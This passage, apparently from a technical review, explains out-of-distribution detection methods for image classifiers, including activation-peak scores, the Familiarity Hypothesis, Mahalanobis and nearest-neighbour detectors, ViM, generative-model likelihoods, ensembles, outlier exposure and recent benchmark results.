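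None of these scores helps detect the scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues studied. As such an input is scaled up further, the largest logit and the energy score eventually grow without limit, and the norm usually does too, so the detector accepts the input as very familiar.

### Looking for peaks inside the network

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called *kernels*, across an image. Each kernel produces a map of responses, called a *channel*, with one value for each position. Just before the output layer, most image classifiers average each map into a single feature, a step called *global pooling*. After averaging, a strong response at a few positions can look the same as a weak response everywhere.

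Wan, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, use the information that pooling removes. They compared CIFAR-10 images with photographs of textures and found that, when a channel's average response was equal, its highest response was usually much higher for the CIFAR-10 images. Their explanation is that each channel has learned to respond to some pattern from the training set. If the pattern is present, the response is large at the few positions where it appears. The score, called NAP, averages a squared ratio over the C channels:

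$$S_{\text{NAP}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\frac{\max A_j}{\operatorname{mean} A_j + \epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here A_j is the map of channel j, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a map has 16 positions. A single response of 8 with zeros elsewhere has a mean of 0.5 and a ratio of 16, which contributes 256 to the sum. A uniform response of 0.5 has the same mean but a ratio of 1, and contributes 1. Pooling reduces both maps to the same value, so a score that uses only pooled features cannot separate them.

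NAP measures how peaked a response is, regardless of its overall strength. If every value in the first map were ten times smaller, the ratio would still be 16. This is a good reason to combine NAP with a score that does depend on strength. Wan and colleagues multiply it by the energy score, after raising each to a power that sets its weight. The average FPR@95 on six OOD datasets was 9.0% for CIFAR-10, compared with 26.6% for the energy score alone, and 32.6% for CIFAR-100, compared with 68.5%. They took the energy figures from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

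The other score, CORES, uses both the highest and the lowest response of each kernel, since Tang and colleagues found that familiar images produce higher peaks and deeper troughs. For the peaks, it computes two numbers from n kernels and a threshold τ:

$$R_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\text{peak}_i - \tau,\, 0), \qquad F_+ = \text{share of kernels with } \text{peak}_i > \tau$$

With a threshold of 2, peaks of 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 exceed it by 4, 3, 1, 0 and 0, so R₊ is 1.6 and F₊ is 0.6. Weaker peaks of 2.5, 2.2, 1, 1 and 0.5 give an R₊ of 0.14 and an F₊ of 0.4. The troughs give R₋ and F₋ in the same way, with a threshold of their own. With the settings in the paper, the score for one layer is

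$$S = (R_+ R_-)^{10} \times F_+ F_-$$

Because of the exponent, the size of the peaks affects the score much more than their number. If no peak reaches the threshold, the score is zero. The method needs no training images, but Tang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on random noise, choosing values that accept as little of it as possible.

CORES uses only some of the kernels. It takes the classes with the highest and lowest outputs, finds the 20% of the last layer's kernels with the largest weights for each, and traces the most influential kernels back through earlier layers. It then averages the scores of four or five layers. Selecting kernels this way cut FPR@95 by about 55% in the comparison on CIFAR-100. A weak response in the kernels that support a particular class is evidently more informative than a weak response in general, which fits the poor results of the feature norm on some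 datasets.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, CORES averaged an FPR@95 of 5.1% on the five OOD datasets. The rate was 47.4% in a near-OOD test with CIFAR-100 images, and between 72% and 78% for two ImageNet networks tested on ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the 1,000 classes. These were still the lowest rates among the eight methods compared. An image that closely resembles the training classes excites many of the same kernels, so the network's response is less useful for detecting it.

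Some OOD inputs also produce responses that are too strong. ReAct, a method from 2021, caps unusually large features before the output layer because, according to Wan and colleagues, OOD inputs tend to trigger extreme activations. This is consistent with the general pattern of weak responses, since a few features can be unusually large while most stay low. Capping can make detection worse, though. On a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, Tang and colleagues measured an average FPR@95 of 98.4% for ReAct and 59.9% for the plain energy score.

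### The Familiarity Hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer propose that the maximum logit works as a detector mainly because familiar features are missing from the image, and that the network does not detect anything new in it. They call this the *Familiarity Hypothesis*.

According to this argument, each feature responds to a pattern that helped to separate the training classes. A new object has fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer of the features with positive weights, and every logit stays low. An aeroplane would score low on "cat" because it lacks whiskers and fur, and its wings would not affect the score.

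Some of the evidence comes from several groups' earlier finding that the feature norm is smaller for new classes. One group found this in a network trained without labels. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features with values above 1. Images of the six known classes averaged about 10 such features, and images of the other four averaged about 6. Images of known classes also had more features above every other threshold except the lowest ones. The smaller norm therefore reflects fewer strongly active features.

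The missing features in this count could respond to background such as grass or sky rather than to the object. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of every object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and aeroplanes, and held back seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. For each photograph of a known class, they made a copy that heavily blurred the object but kept the background sharp. If a feature's value changed between the two, the feature depended at least partly on the object.

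They sorted the features by two criteria: whether blurring lowered or raised the feature on average, and whether its weight for the class in question was positive or negative. A feature that falls when the object is blurred responds to something present in the object. One that rises responds to something the object normally lacks. They then took the photographs of held-back classes and calculated how much each group of features lowered the top logit, compared with an average photograph of that class. These are the results for the photograph with the lowest maximum logit:

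| Effect of blurring on the feature | Weight | Reduction in the logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | positive | 6.23 |
| Rises | negative | 1.11 |
| Falls | negative | 0.13 |
| Rises | positive | 0.05 |

About 83% of the total comes from features that normally count in favour of the class but were weak or absent here. The next largest share comes from features that count against the class and were more active than usual. The hypothesis predicts this pattern. Across all 857 photographs of held-back classes, the features in the top row accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In photographs that the detector missed, the contribution of these features reversed, because the new objects activated them more strongly than an average known object does.

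Dietterich and Guyer sorted the features by how they changed when known objects were blurred, and left out those that hardly changed. This probably excluded any feature that responded only to new objects. The results show that the absence of familiar features can explain the score, but they are weaker evidence that nothing in the network responds to novelty.

### Predictions about scores and extra classes

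Dietterich and Guyer also used the hypothesis to predict that the maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average. The Mahalanobis method weights features the same way for every class, while each logit has its own weights for the features relevant to its class. The table gives the AUROC for separating known from held-back classes.

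| Dataset (known/new classes) | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | DICE | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (6/4) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10/10) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6/4) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier (1,000/1,000) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder (1,000/1,000) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

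The Mahalanobis method did badly throughout, and on ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet) it was slightly worse than chance. The maximum logit's lead over the maximum softmax probability is much smaller. It is 0.005 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum logit's own results had a standard deviation of 0.035 across different choices of held-out classes. DICE sets 90% of the output weights to zero, including all the negative ones, and then computes the energy score. Its results are very close to the maximum logit's, which suggests that most of the signal lies in a small number of features that count in favour of a class, as the hypothesis implies.

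Still, the prediction does not hold everywhere. In Wan and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, with OOD images from six other datasets, the Mahalanobis method has an AUROC of 82.7% and the energy score 81.2%. So the size of the gap depends on the test, and a poor Mahalanobis result could have causes other than the one Dietterich and Guyer propose.

If detection depends on familiar features, a network with richer features should also detect new classes better. Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 CIFAR-100 classes as known and 10 as new, and trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they computed the maximum logit over the 10 known classes. The AUROC rose from 0.757 with the first network to 0.886 with the second.

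The extra classes made the features more selective, as expected. With ordinary training, most features were active on 30–50% of the known images, and none on fewer than 20%. With the extra classes, many features were active less often, and five were active on at most 2% of the images. A feature that responds to only a few kinds of object is less likely to respond to a new kind by accident. New classes still activated fewer features than known ones, and the Mahalanobis method still reached only 0.588, so the extra classes strengthened the familiarity signal, but the network still represented unfamiliar objects poorly.

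The gain may be smaller on other datasets. CIFAR-100 consists of groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree, so the 80 extra classes probably included some closely related to many of the new ones. The second network also trained on nine times as many classes, and the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of more data.

According to Dietterich and Guyer, the same limit applies to more elaborate detectors. ODIN, the method in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, alters an image slightly to raise its softmax maximum, on the theory that this raises it more for known classes. Dietterich and Guyer did not see that difference in their own experiments, and the result is still a softmax score. They expect only modest gains from combining several networks to estimate uncertainty, unless the networks learn different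 features. As an analogy, they cite a 1970 experiment in which kittens that saw only vertical or only horizontal stripes for their first months were afterwards almost blind to lines in the other direction.

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) studied how networks represent unseen concepts, which is relevant to the hypothesis but does not test it directly. They gave two ImageNet classifiers photographs of rangoli (a South Asian decorative art) and microscope images, neither of which is an ImageNet class. They converted each image's features into proportions that add up to 1 and compared them with the average proportions for that kind of image. The proportions varied much more around the average for rangoli and microscope images than for cats, dogs and cars, and the classifiers spread the rangoli and microscope images over many unrelated labels.

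We would expect this if a network has no features dedicated to rangoli. But turning features into proportions removes the strength of the response. A strong response of (2, 0.5) and a weak one of (0.4, 0.1) both become (0.8, 0.2), so the study cannot show whether the unfamiliar images produced weaker responses. It does suggest the pattern of activity contains information about unfamiliarity that a measure of strength would miss.

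### Where a familiarity detector fails

If a detector reacts to missing features, it should raise a false alarm when something hides a known object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs, treating blur as an extreme form of occlusion. The AUROC for separating known from new objects was 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642–0.700) with sharp photographs. When they blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp, it fell to 0.540 (0.509–0.571), not far above chance. The intervals do not overlap. A real obstacle also adds features of its own, so the detector might do better or worse on a dog behind a sofa than on a blurred dog. The detector was already weak before any blurring, which limits what the exact size of the drop can show.

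They also predicted that an attacker could easily hide a new object by raising one logit, but did not test it. The method they had in mind, the fast gradient sign method, calculates how each pixel value affects the output and shifts all of them slightly in the helpful direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x z_k(x)\big)$$

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If the logit changes by 0.05 on average per unit change in each value, shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the logit adds about 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1.5. The change is barely visible because it is spread over the whole image. The altered noise images that Hein and colleagues used against an ordinary network make it plausible that such a change could hide a new object from the detector, although their test measured softmax confidence and did not start from photographs of new objects. Dietterich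 and Guyer mention that an attacker might also lower the logits of a known object to cause false alarms.

A third weakness can arise without an attacker, when an image contains both a familiar and an unfamiliar object. In a photograph of a cat sitting in front of an unfamiliar machine, the cat activates all the usual features and the cat logit is high, so the detector misses the machine. The paper does not test this prediction either, but it follows almost directly from taking the maximum over classes. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one. That works only if the object finder picks out the machine, and a finder trained on known classes might not. They therefore recommend research on detectors of generic "interesting image content", which would mark any region that seems to contain something. A marked region that activates few learned features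 could then count as a new object, even with a cat beside it.

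## Detectors that compare an input with the training data or learn from outliers

A fox can activate a network's features as strongly overall as a cat does, but no cat in the training set combines pointed ears with a long muzzle. A detector can detect that difference by storing the training features and measuring how far each new input's features lie from them.

### Distance to a class average

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known detector of this kind. They trained a classifier as usual, ran the training images through it again, and stored the average feature vector μ_c of each class. They also stored one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how much each feature varies around its class average and how pairs of features vary together. The score of an input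 with features g is the negative of its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the closest class average:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(g-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (g-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix scales each deviation according to how much variation is normal in that direction. For example, the cat class might have an average of 2 for the ear feature and 0.5 for the muzzle feature, with variances of 1 and 0.01 and no correlation between them.

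| Features of the input | Ordinary distance to the cat average | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1² / 1 = 1 |
| (2, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.4² / 0.01 = 16 |

The input in the second row is closer in ordinary distance, but its muzzle response is four standard deviations from normal. The distance also depends on how the features are correlated. If both features had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, an input with both features 1 above average would have a squared distance of about 1, while an input with one feature 1 above and the other 1 below would have a squared distance of 20.

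The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier built on these distributions produces probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But a softmax classifier can also take features with other distributions, so this doesn't prove that its features are Gaussian. Sharing the matrix also avoids a practical problem. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, a 2019 paper, explains that a class's own covariance matrix can't be reliably inverted if the class has fewer training images than the network has features. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but ImageNet has only about 1,000 images per class.

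The original results also depended on two steps that Lee's group added to the basic score: altering each image slightly to raise its score, and combining the distances from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a threshold that accepted 95% of it, the basic score caught 54.5% of images of house numbers, and adding both steps raised this to 96.4%. Most later work uses only the last layer before the logits.

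In many networks the Gaussian assumption fails. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet transformers on one OOD dataset. The network with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while the one with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 31.3%. In the more accurate network, the feature norm varied far more than a Gaussian fit would predict, both between classes and within them. An image's Mahalanobis distance rose with its feature norm, whether or not the image was familiar. The detector often missed black or single-colour images because they activate the network so little. A Mahalanobis detector can therefore accept an input whose response is weak enough for a feature-norm detector to flag.

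Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its norm before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances. This improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet networks. However, the normalised vectors, like the proportions that Ponde and colleagues used, omit the strength of the response, which is a signal that other detectors use.

### Subtracting what all images share

The Mahalanobis distance sums contributions from every direction in feature space, including directions unrelated to class. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined these contributions for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The OOD images had larger distances than familiar images in the 120 directions where features varied most. The two sets had similar distances in all the other directions, and the sum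 of those distances was large enough to hide the difference.

If 500 such directions each contribute 1 on average to the squared distance, they add about 500 in total, with a standard deviation of about 32 from image to image. An informative direction that adds 2 for a familiar image and 12 for an OOD one makes little difference to that sum. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance removes most of the shared part by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without labels:

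$$\text{RMD}_c = \text{MD}_c - \text{MD}_0$$

MD_c is the squared distance to class c, and MD_0 is the squared distance to the overall average, computed with the overall covariance. In the 500 uninformative directions, the class and overall Gaussians are nearly the same, so their terms cancel when MD_0 is subtracted from MD_c. In an informative direction, the overall Gaussian is wider because it covers every class, so MD_0 is smaller and subtracting it removes only part of the distance to the class.

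The relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0% in the CIFAR-100 test, but the maximum softmax probability already reached 80.1%. With a vision transformer pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions, leaving little for the subtraction to correct.

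### Distance to stored images

A class average can lie where the class has no members. Suppose half the training cats have an ear response near 1, because they are curled up, and half have one near 3. An unfamiliar image with a response of 2 matches the average, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, even though no training cat has a response near 2.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming a shape by storing the features of the training images themselves. They divide each feature vector by its norm, do the same for the new input, and sort the stored vectors by distance. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest:

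$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert \hat g - \hat g_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \hat g = g/\lVert g\rVert$$

If the sorted distances are 0.05, 0.41 and 0.44, the score is −0.05 for k = 1 and −0.44 for k = 3. A larger k prevents one odd training image from making an input look familiar. The method still assumes that the network places unfamiliar images away from familiar ones, which may not hold if the network has no feature that separates them.

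Normalising the vectors lowered FPR@95 by 61 percentage points in a test on ImageNet. Familiar images tend to have larger feature norms in these networks, so without normalisation even two familiar images can be far apart.

The main drawback is memory use. Storing 2,048 features for each of a million ImageNet images takes about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 25 megabytes for the class averages and shared covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis method. But Sun's group did just as well with a random 1% of the images, after reducing k from 1,000 to 10 to match the smaller sample. The average FPR@95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. The same search can also return whatever is stored with the neighbours, such as a label or a passage of text, so it can help answer a query as well as flag an unfamiliar input.

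### Combining features and logits

A ResNet-50 for ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. There are therefore at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit. A detector that uses only logits misses any evidence in these directions, while a feature distance on its own ignores the output weights that connect features to classes. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines both sources. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, build it in three steps:

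1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, and store them as the *principal subspace*. The part of a new feature vector outside this subspace is its *residual* r.
2. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant α to get a "virtual" logit. Choose α so that the virtual logit and the largest real logit have the same average on training images.
3. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The probability of the virtual class is the score, so here a high score means unfamiliar.

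$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}{\sum_k e^{z_k} + e^{\alpha\lVert r\rVert}}$$

If the largest logit averages 10 on training images and the residual averages 2, then α is 5. An input with logits of (10, 2, 1) and a residual of 2 has a virtual logit of 10 and a score of 0.50. With the same logits and a residual of 3, the virtual logit is 15 and the score is 0.993. The first input has an average residual and an average top logit, so a score of 0.50 is ordinary for a familiar image and does not mean a 50% chance that the image is OOD.

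ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α‖r‖ minus the energy score from the previous section. Unlike PreLoad's added class, the virtual class needs no training. However, ViM assumes that familiar features stay close to a flat subspace, so it has little basis for detecting an unfamiliar image whose features also stay close to that subspace.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, measured ViM on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its AUROC was 92.6% for far-OOD images, compared with 85.2% for the maximum softmax probability. For near-OOD images, ViM did worse than the softmax score, at 72.0% against 76.0%.

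### A within-class signal for near-OOD inputs

A wolf that the network labels "dog" may activate all the usual dog features, so Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, tests whether those features occur in proportions normal for dogs.

PLUS starts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large set of directions, here 6,144, and approximates each feature vector as a combination of a few of them. For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions most active on that class's training images and stores the average and covariance of the class's features along them. A few hundred images are enough to estimate a 16 × 16 matrix, so each class can have its own covariance.

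For a new input, the classifier first predicts a class. PLUS computes the squared Mahalanobis distance z within that class's 16 directions and adds it to the score of an existing detector A:

$$S = \tilde S_A + 0.5\,\tilde z$$

High values here mean that the input is unfamiliar. The tildes mean that both scores are rescaled to have the same average and spread on correctly classified familiar images.

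Shin and Kim added z to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Each network's average gain was between 3.1 and 7.8 points, but large gains by weak detectors inflate these averages. GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients, rose from 39.3% to 59.4% on one transformer, still far behind the best methods. Mahalanobis++ gained 1.2 points on the same transformer and 3.5 on a ResNet-50, where it reached 78.2%. AUROC sometimes fell on individual far-OOD datasets, by at most about 1.8 points.

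The gain over Mahalanobis++ disappeared when 16 random directions replaced the selected ones, and nearly disappeared on the ResNet-50 when all classes shared one covariance. The sparse autoencoder seems less important, because choosing the directions in which each class varies most worked slightly better on two of the three main networks, though worse on the ResNet-50. These are the developers' own results, and the best near-OOD figures on those three networks are below 82%.

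### Why a likely image can be unfamiliar

All these methods use features from a classifier. A *generative model* instead learns a probability density p(x) over the images themselves. Training raises the density at the training images, which lowers it elsewhere because a density must integrate to 1. An image with a low p(x), its *likelihood* under the model, should therefore be unfamiliar. Researchers had proposed this test for neural networks by 1994.

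Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value using the model, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

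| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own animals and vehicles. The difference was about 3,300 bits per image of 3,072 values. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, but a Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers. Nalisnick's group explained the gap for a simplified version of Glow, using the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density. Roughly, images that vary little can lie closer to the peak of the density than the training images do.

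An image can have a high density without being *typical*, meaning the sort of image that the model would generate. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is all heads. But nearly every run has between 550 and 650 heads, because vastly more sequences have that many, even though each one is less probable than all heads.

Images behave similarly because they have so many dimensions. A Gaussian over 3,072 pixel values, with a standard deviation of σ in each, has its highest density at the centre, but almost all samples lie about σ√3072, or 55σ, away from it. If the centre is a plain grey image, the model will almost never generate anything like it.

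Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore check whether the likelihood is normal instead of whether it is high:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } \big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \varepsilon$$

H is the average of −log p over the training images, and ε is set using held-out familiar images. For the CIFAR-10 model, an image at 2.4 bits per dimension would be suspect because it is too likely. The full test averages −log p over a batch of inputs. This makes a shift easier to detect, but the test is then less useful for judging a single image.

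The test detected several of the OOD datasets that plain likelihood had failed to detect, but results for the same pair of datasets varied sharply between generative models. It also misses OOD images whose likelihood is normal. Choi and colleagues, who reported the same paradox, considered typicality as an explanation and decided that it was not a crucial factor.

The problem may affect Mahalanobis detectors too, because their score is the logarithm of a Gaussian density, up to constants. With 1,024 Gaussian features, a familiar image should have a squared distance of about 1,024 from its class average. An image with a squared distance of 200 would be extremely unusual, but the detector would score it as very familiar. The single-colour images that Müller and Hein describe may be examples.

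### When several networks disagree

A prediction of 50% cat and 50% dog can have two causes. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the input. For example, a photograph may be too blurred for anyone to identify the animal, and more training data would not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty, which is more relevant to OOD detection, comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and suitable data could reduce it.

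An *ensemble* estimates both by training several networks on the same task from different random starting weights. If M networks give the predictions p₁ to p_M, with average p̄, the uncertainty of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

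H is the *entropy*, which is 0 bits when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two classes. I is the remainder, which is zero if all the networks agree. Three cases with two networks show how this works.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% cat | 50% cat | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95% cat | 5% cat | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
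| 95% cat | 95% cat | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% cat in both of the first two rows, so its maximum softmax probability is the same. The decomposition differs between the rows because the networks disagree in the second.

The same formula also follows from a *Bayesian neural network*, which replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, given the training data. Averaging over the whole distribution is impractical for a large network, so engineers draw a few sets of weights from an approximation of it and treat them as an ensemble.

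As Dietterich and Guyer warned, an ensemble helps little if its networks learn the same features. The third row could then be an aeroplane whose tail fin activates a cat's-ear feature in both networks. The first row could also be an aeroplane if both networks default to the same constant output of 50%, and the formula would then attribute all the uncertainty to the image. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to train and run the classifier by M. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests distance from the training features as another estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which needs only one network.

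### Training on outliers

An engineer who can collect examples of irrelevant images can train the classifier on them directly. *Outlier exposure* adds a term to the usual loss that rewards even predictions on an outlier x̃:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde x)$$

Here y is the correct label of the familiar image x, K is the number of classes and λ weights the second term. With two classes, an outlier to which the network assigns 94% cat and 6% dog adds 1.44λ to the loss, while an even split adds the minimum, 0.69λ. Hein and colleagues applied a penalty with the same aim to noise, but it barely changed confidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects, which is a good reason to use real images as outliers.

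The alternative is to label every outlier as "none of these", the extra class described earlier. Each outlier then adds

$$-\lambda \log p_{K+1}(\tilde x)$$

The extra class gives the network separate outputs for doubt and novelty. Under outlier exposure, a photograph of a cat beside a dog and a photograph of a sofa may both get evenly split probabilities. With the extra class, the first can still be split between cat and dog while the second goes to "none of these". Sun and colleagues describe a third option, training the network to give outliers higher energy (a lower energy score) so that their overall logit level falls.

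Both losses need labelled familiar images and a separate collection of outliers. The outliers don't need class labels, but they must not include the known classes. Cat images left in the outlier set would train the network to be less confident about cats under outlier exposure, or to assign them to the extra class. The collection should also include images close to the known classes, because otherwise neither loss does much to train the network to separate a fox from a dog. Wang and colleagues avoid outlier data in ViM partly because a detector trained on outliers can become biased towards the kinds of outlier in its training set.

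Some methods generate outliers instead of collecting them. One that Wang's group cites trains a generative network to produce images close to the familiar ones, then trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for those images. VOS, a 2022 method, synthesises outliers to shape the classifier's decision boundary. Generating outliers removes the need for an auxiliary dataset, but they still have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive in use.

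## How well detectors work on images, text classifiers and scientific data

A published AUROC or FPR@95 applies to one detector on one network, tested on one set of unfamiliar inputs. Recent benchmarks have varied the network, the inputs and the kind of data, and a detector that performs best in one setup is often unremarkable in another.

### The same detector on differently trained networks

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. Some were trained on images altered to mislead them, some on blends of two photographs, and some began training without labels. The eight OOD datasets contained near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, pictures of digits and clothing, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a failed sensor.

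No detector performed best throughout. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, at only 5.15 out of 21. GRAM had an average rank of 6.54, with a narrower confidence interval.

The researchers also split the variation in AUROC by source. The category of OOD images accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of detector and network came second at 21%, far more than the choice of detector or network alone. When they excluded the near-OOD images, on which all the detectors struggle, the pairing accounted for 33%.

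Some detectors depend on activation patterns that a newer training recipe removes. Training on blended photographs, for example, compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logit, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. SCALE and ReAct gave their best or nearly best results on the network trained with the original recipe, probably because their developers worked with similar networks. GRAM scored only 1.7 points lower on average than it did on that network. Krumpl's group retuned the detectors for every network, using a validation set that included OOD images, so outdated settings do not explain the losses. An operator with no OOD examples for tuning could get worse results.

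Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original training recipe (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, the correlation was −0.08, which is too weak to show much harm but suggests that further gains in accuracy do not by themselves improve detection. Most of the low-accuracy networks had trained on misleading images, which may partly explain the initial rise.

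The best detector can differ between fields. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, tested 22 detectors on images from Daya Bay in Shenzhen, where blooms of some species can clog the water intake of a nuclear power plant. They treated 54 common or important categories as familiar, 26 rarer kinds of plankton as near-OOD, and 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles as far-OOD. All the images came from one collection, so a detector could not succeed just by detecting a change of camera. ViM did best, especially on far-OOD images, although on an ImageNet ResNet-50 it had done worse than the maximum softmax probability at near-OOD detection. But Han and colleagues report each detector's results with the network that suited it best. This hides how much performance depends on the network, an effect Krumpl's group measured,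 and an operator has to choose one network for everything.

### Mistakes in the test sets

If a test set of supposedly unfamiliar images includes objects the classifier was trained to recognise, such as dogs, a detector is penalised for correctly accepting them. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured this effect on eleven older ImageNet test sets. An earlier team had sampled 400 images from each set and removed every image that contained an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a large classifier called EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each set, the average FPR@95 was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. On a set of plant and animal species, it fell from 40.2% to 15.1%.

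The cleaned samples are small, some with only about 150 images, and choosing the best of 21 detectors on a small sample favours a lucky result. Luck could explain a few points of the improvement but is very unlikely to explain 25.

The same group then built a much harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. One photograph in its validation set is labelled "electric ray" but shows a Denison barb, a fish that is not among the 1,000 classes. A recent project to relabel all 50,000 validation images had left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using a description written by a language model, a reverse image search and pictures of the most similar known classes. A third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 655 images showed an identifiable object outside the 1,000 classes, 962 contained a known class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use.

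The table gives the FPR@95, in per cent, of the best of the 21 detectors for each combination of network and test set.

| OOD test set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NINCO | 59.4 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1 | 18.8 |
| IN1k-OOD | 63.7 | 48.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2 | 65.0 |

The lowest figure for any of the eight classifiers on the new set was 64.4%. Sampling error is at most about 4 points, so the set's small size does not explain the difference. The way the images were selected explains at least part of it, because people had already checked every image and accepted it as a member of some ImageNet class. The set therefore tests detectors on the most deceptive inputs, and most unfamiliar images in practice will be easier to detect.

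Models that match images with text did better. They can compare a photograph with the names of the known classes and with a second list of other names, and flag it if names on the second list fit better. Rozumnyi and colleagues built the second list by asking a language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, which brought the best model's FPR@95 down to 51.3%. When the list contained the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test set, that model's FPR@95 was 6.0%. The model could therefore tell a Denison barb from a ray, provided that "Denison barb" was on the list.

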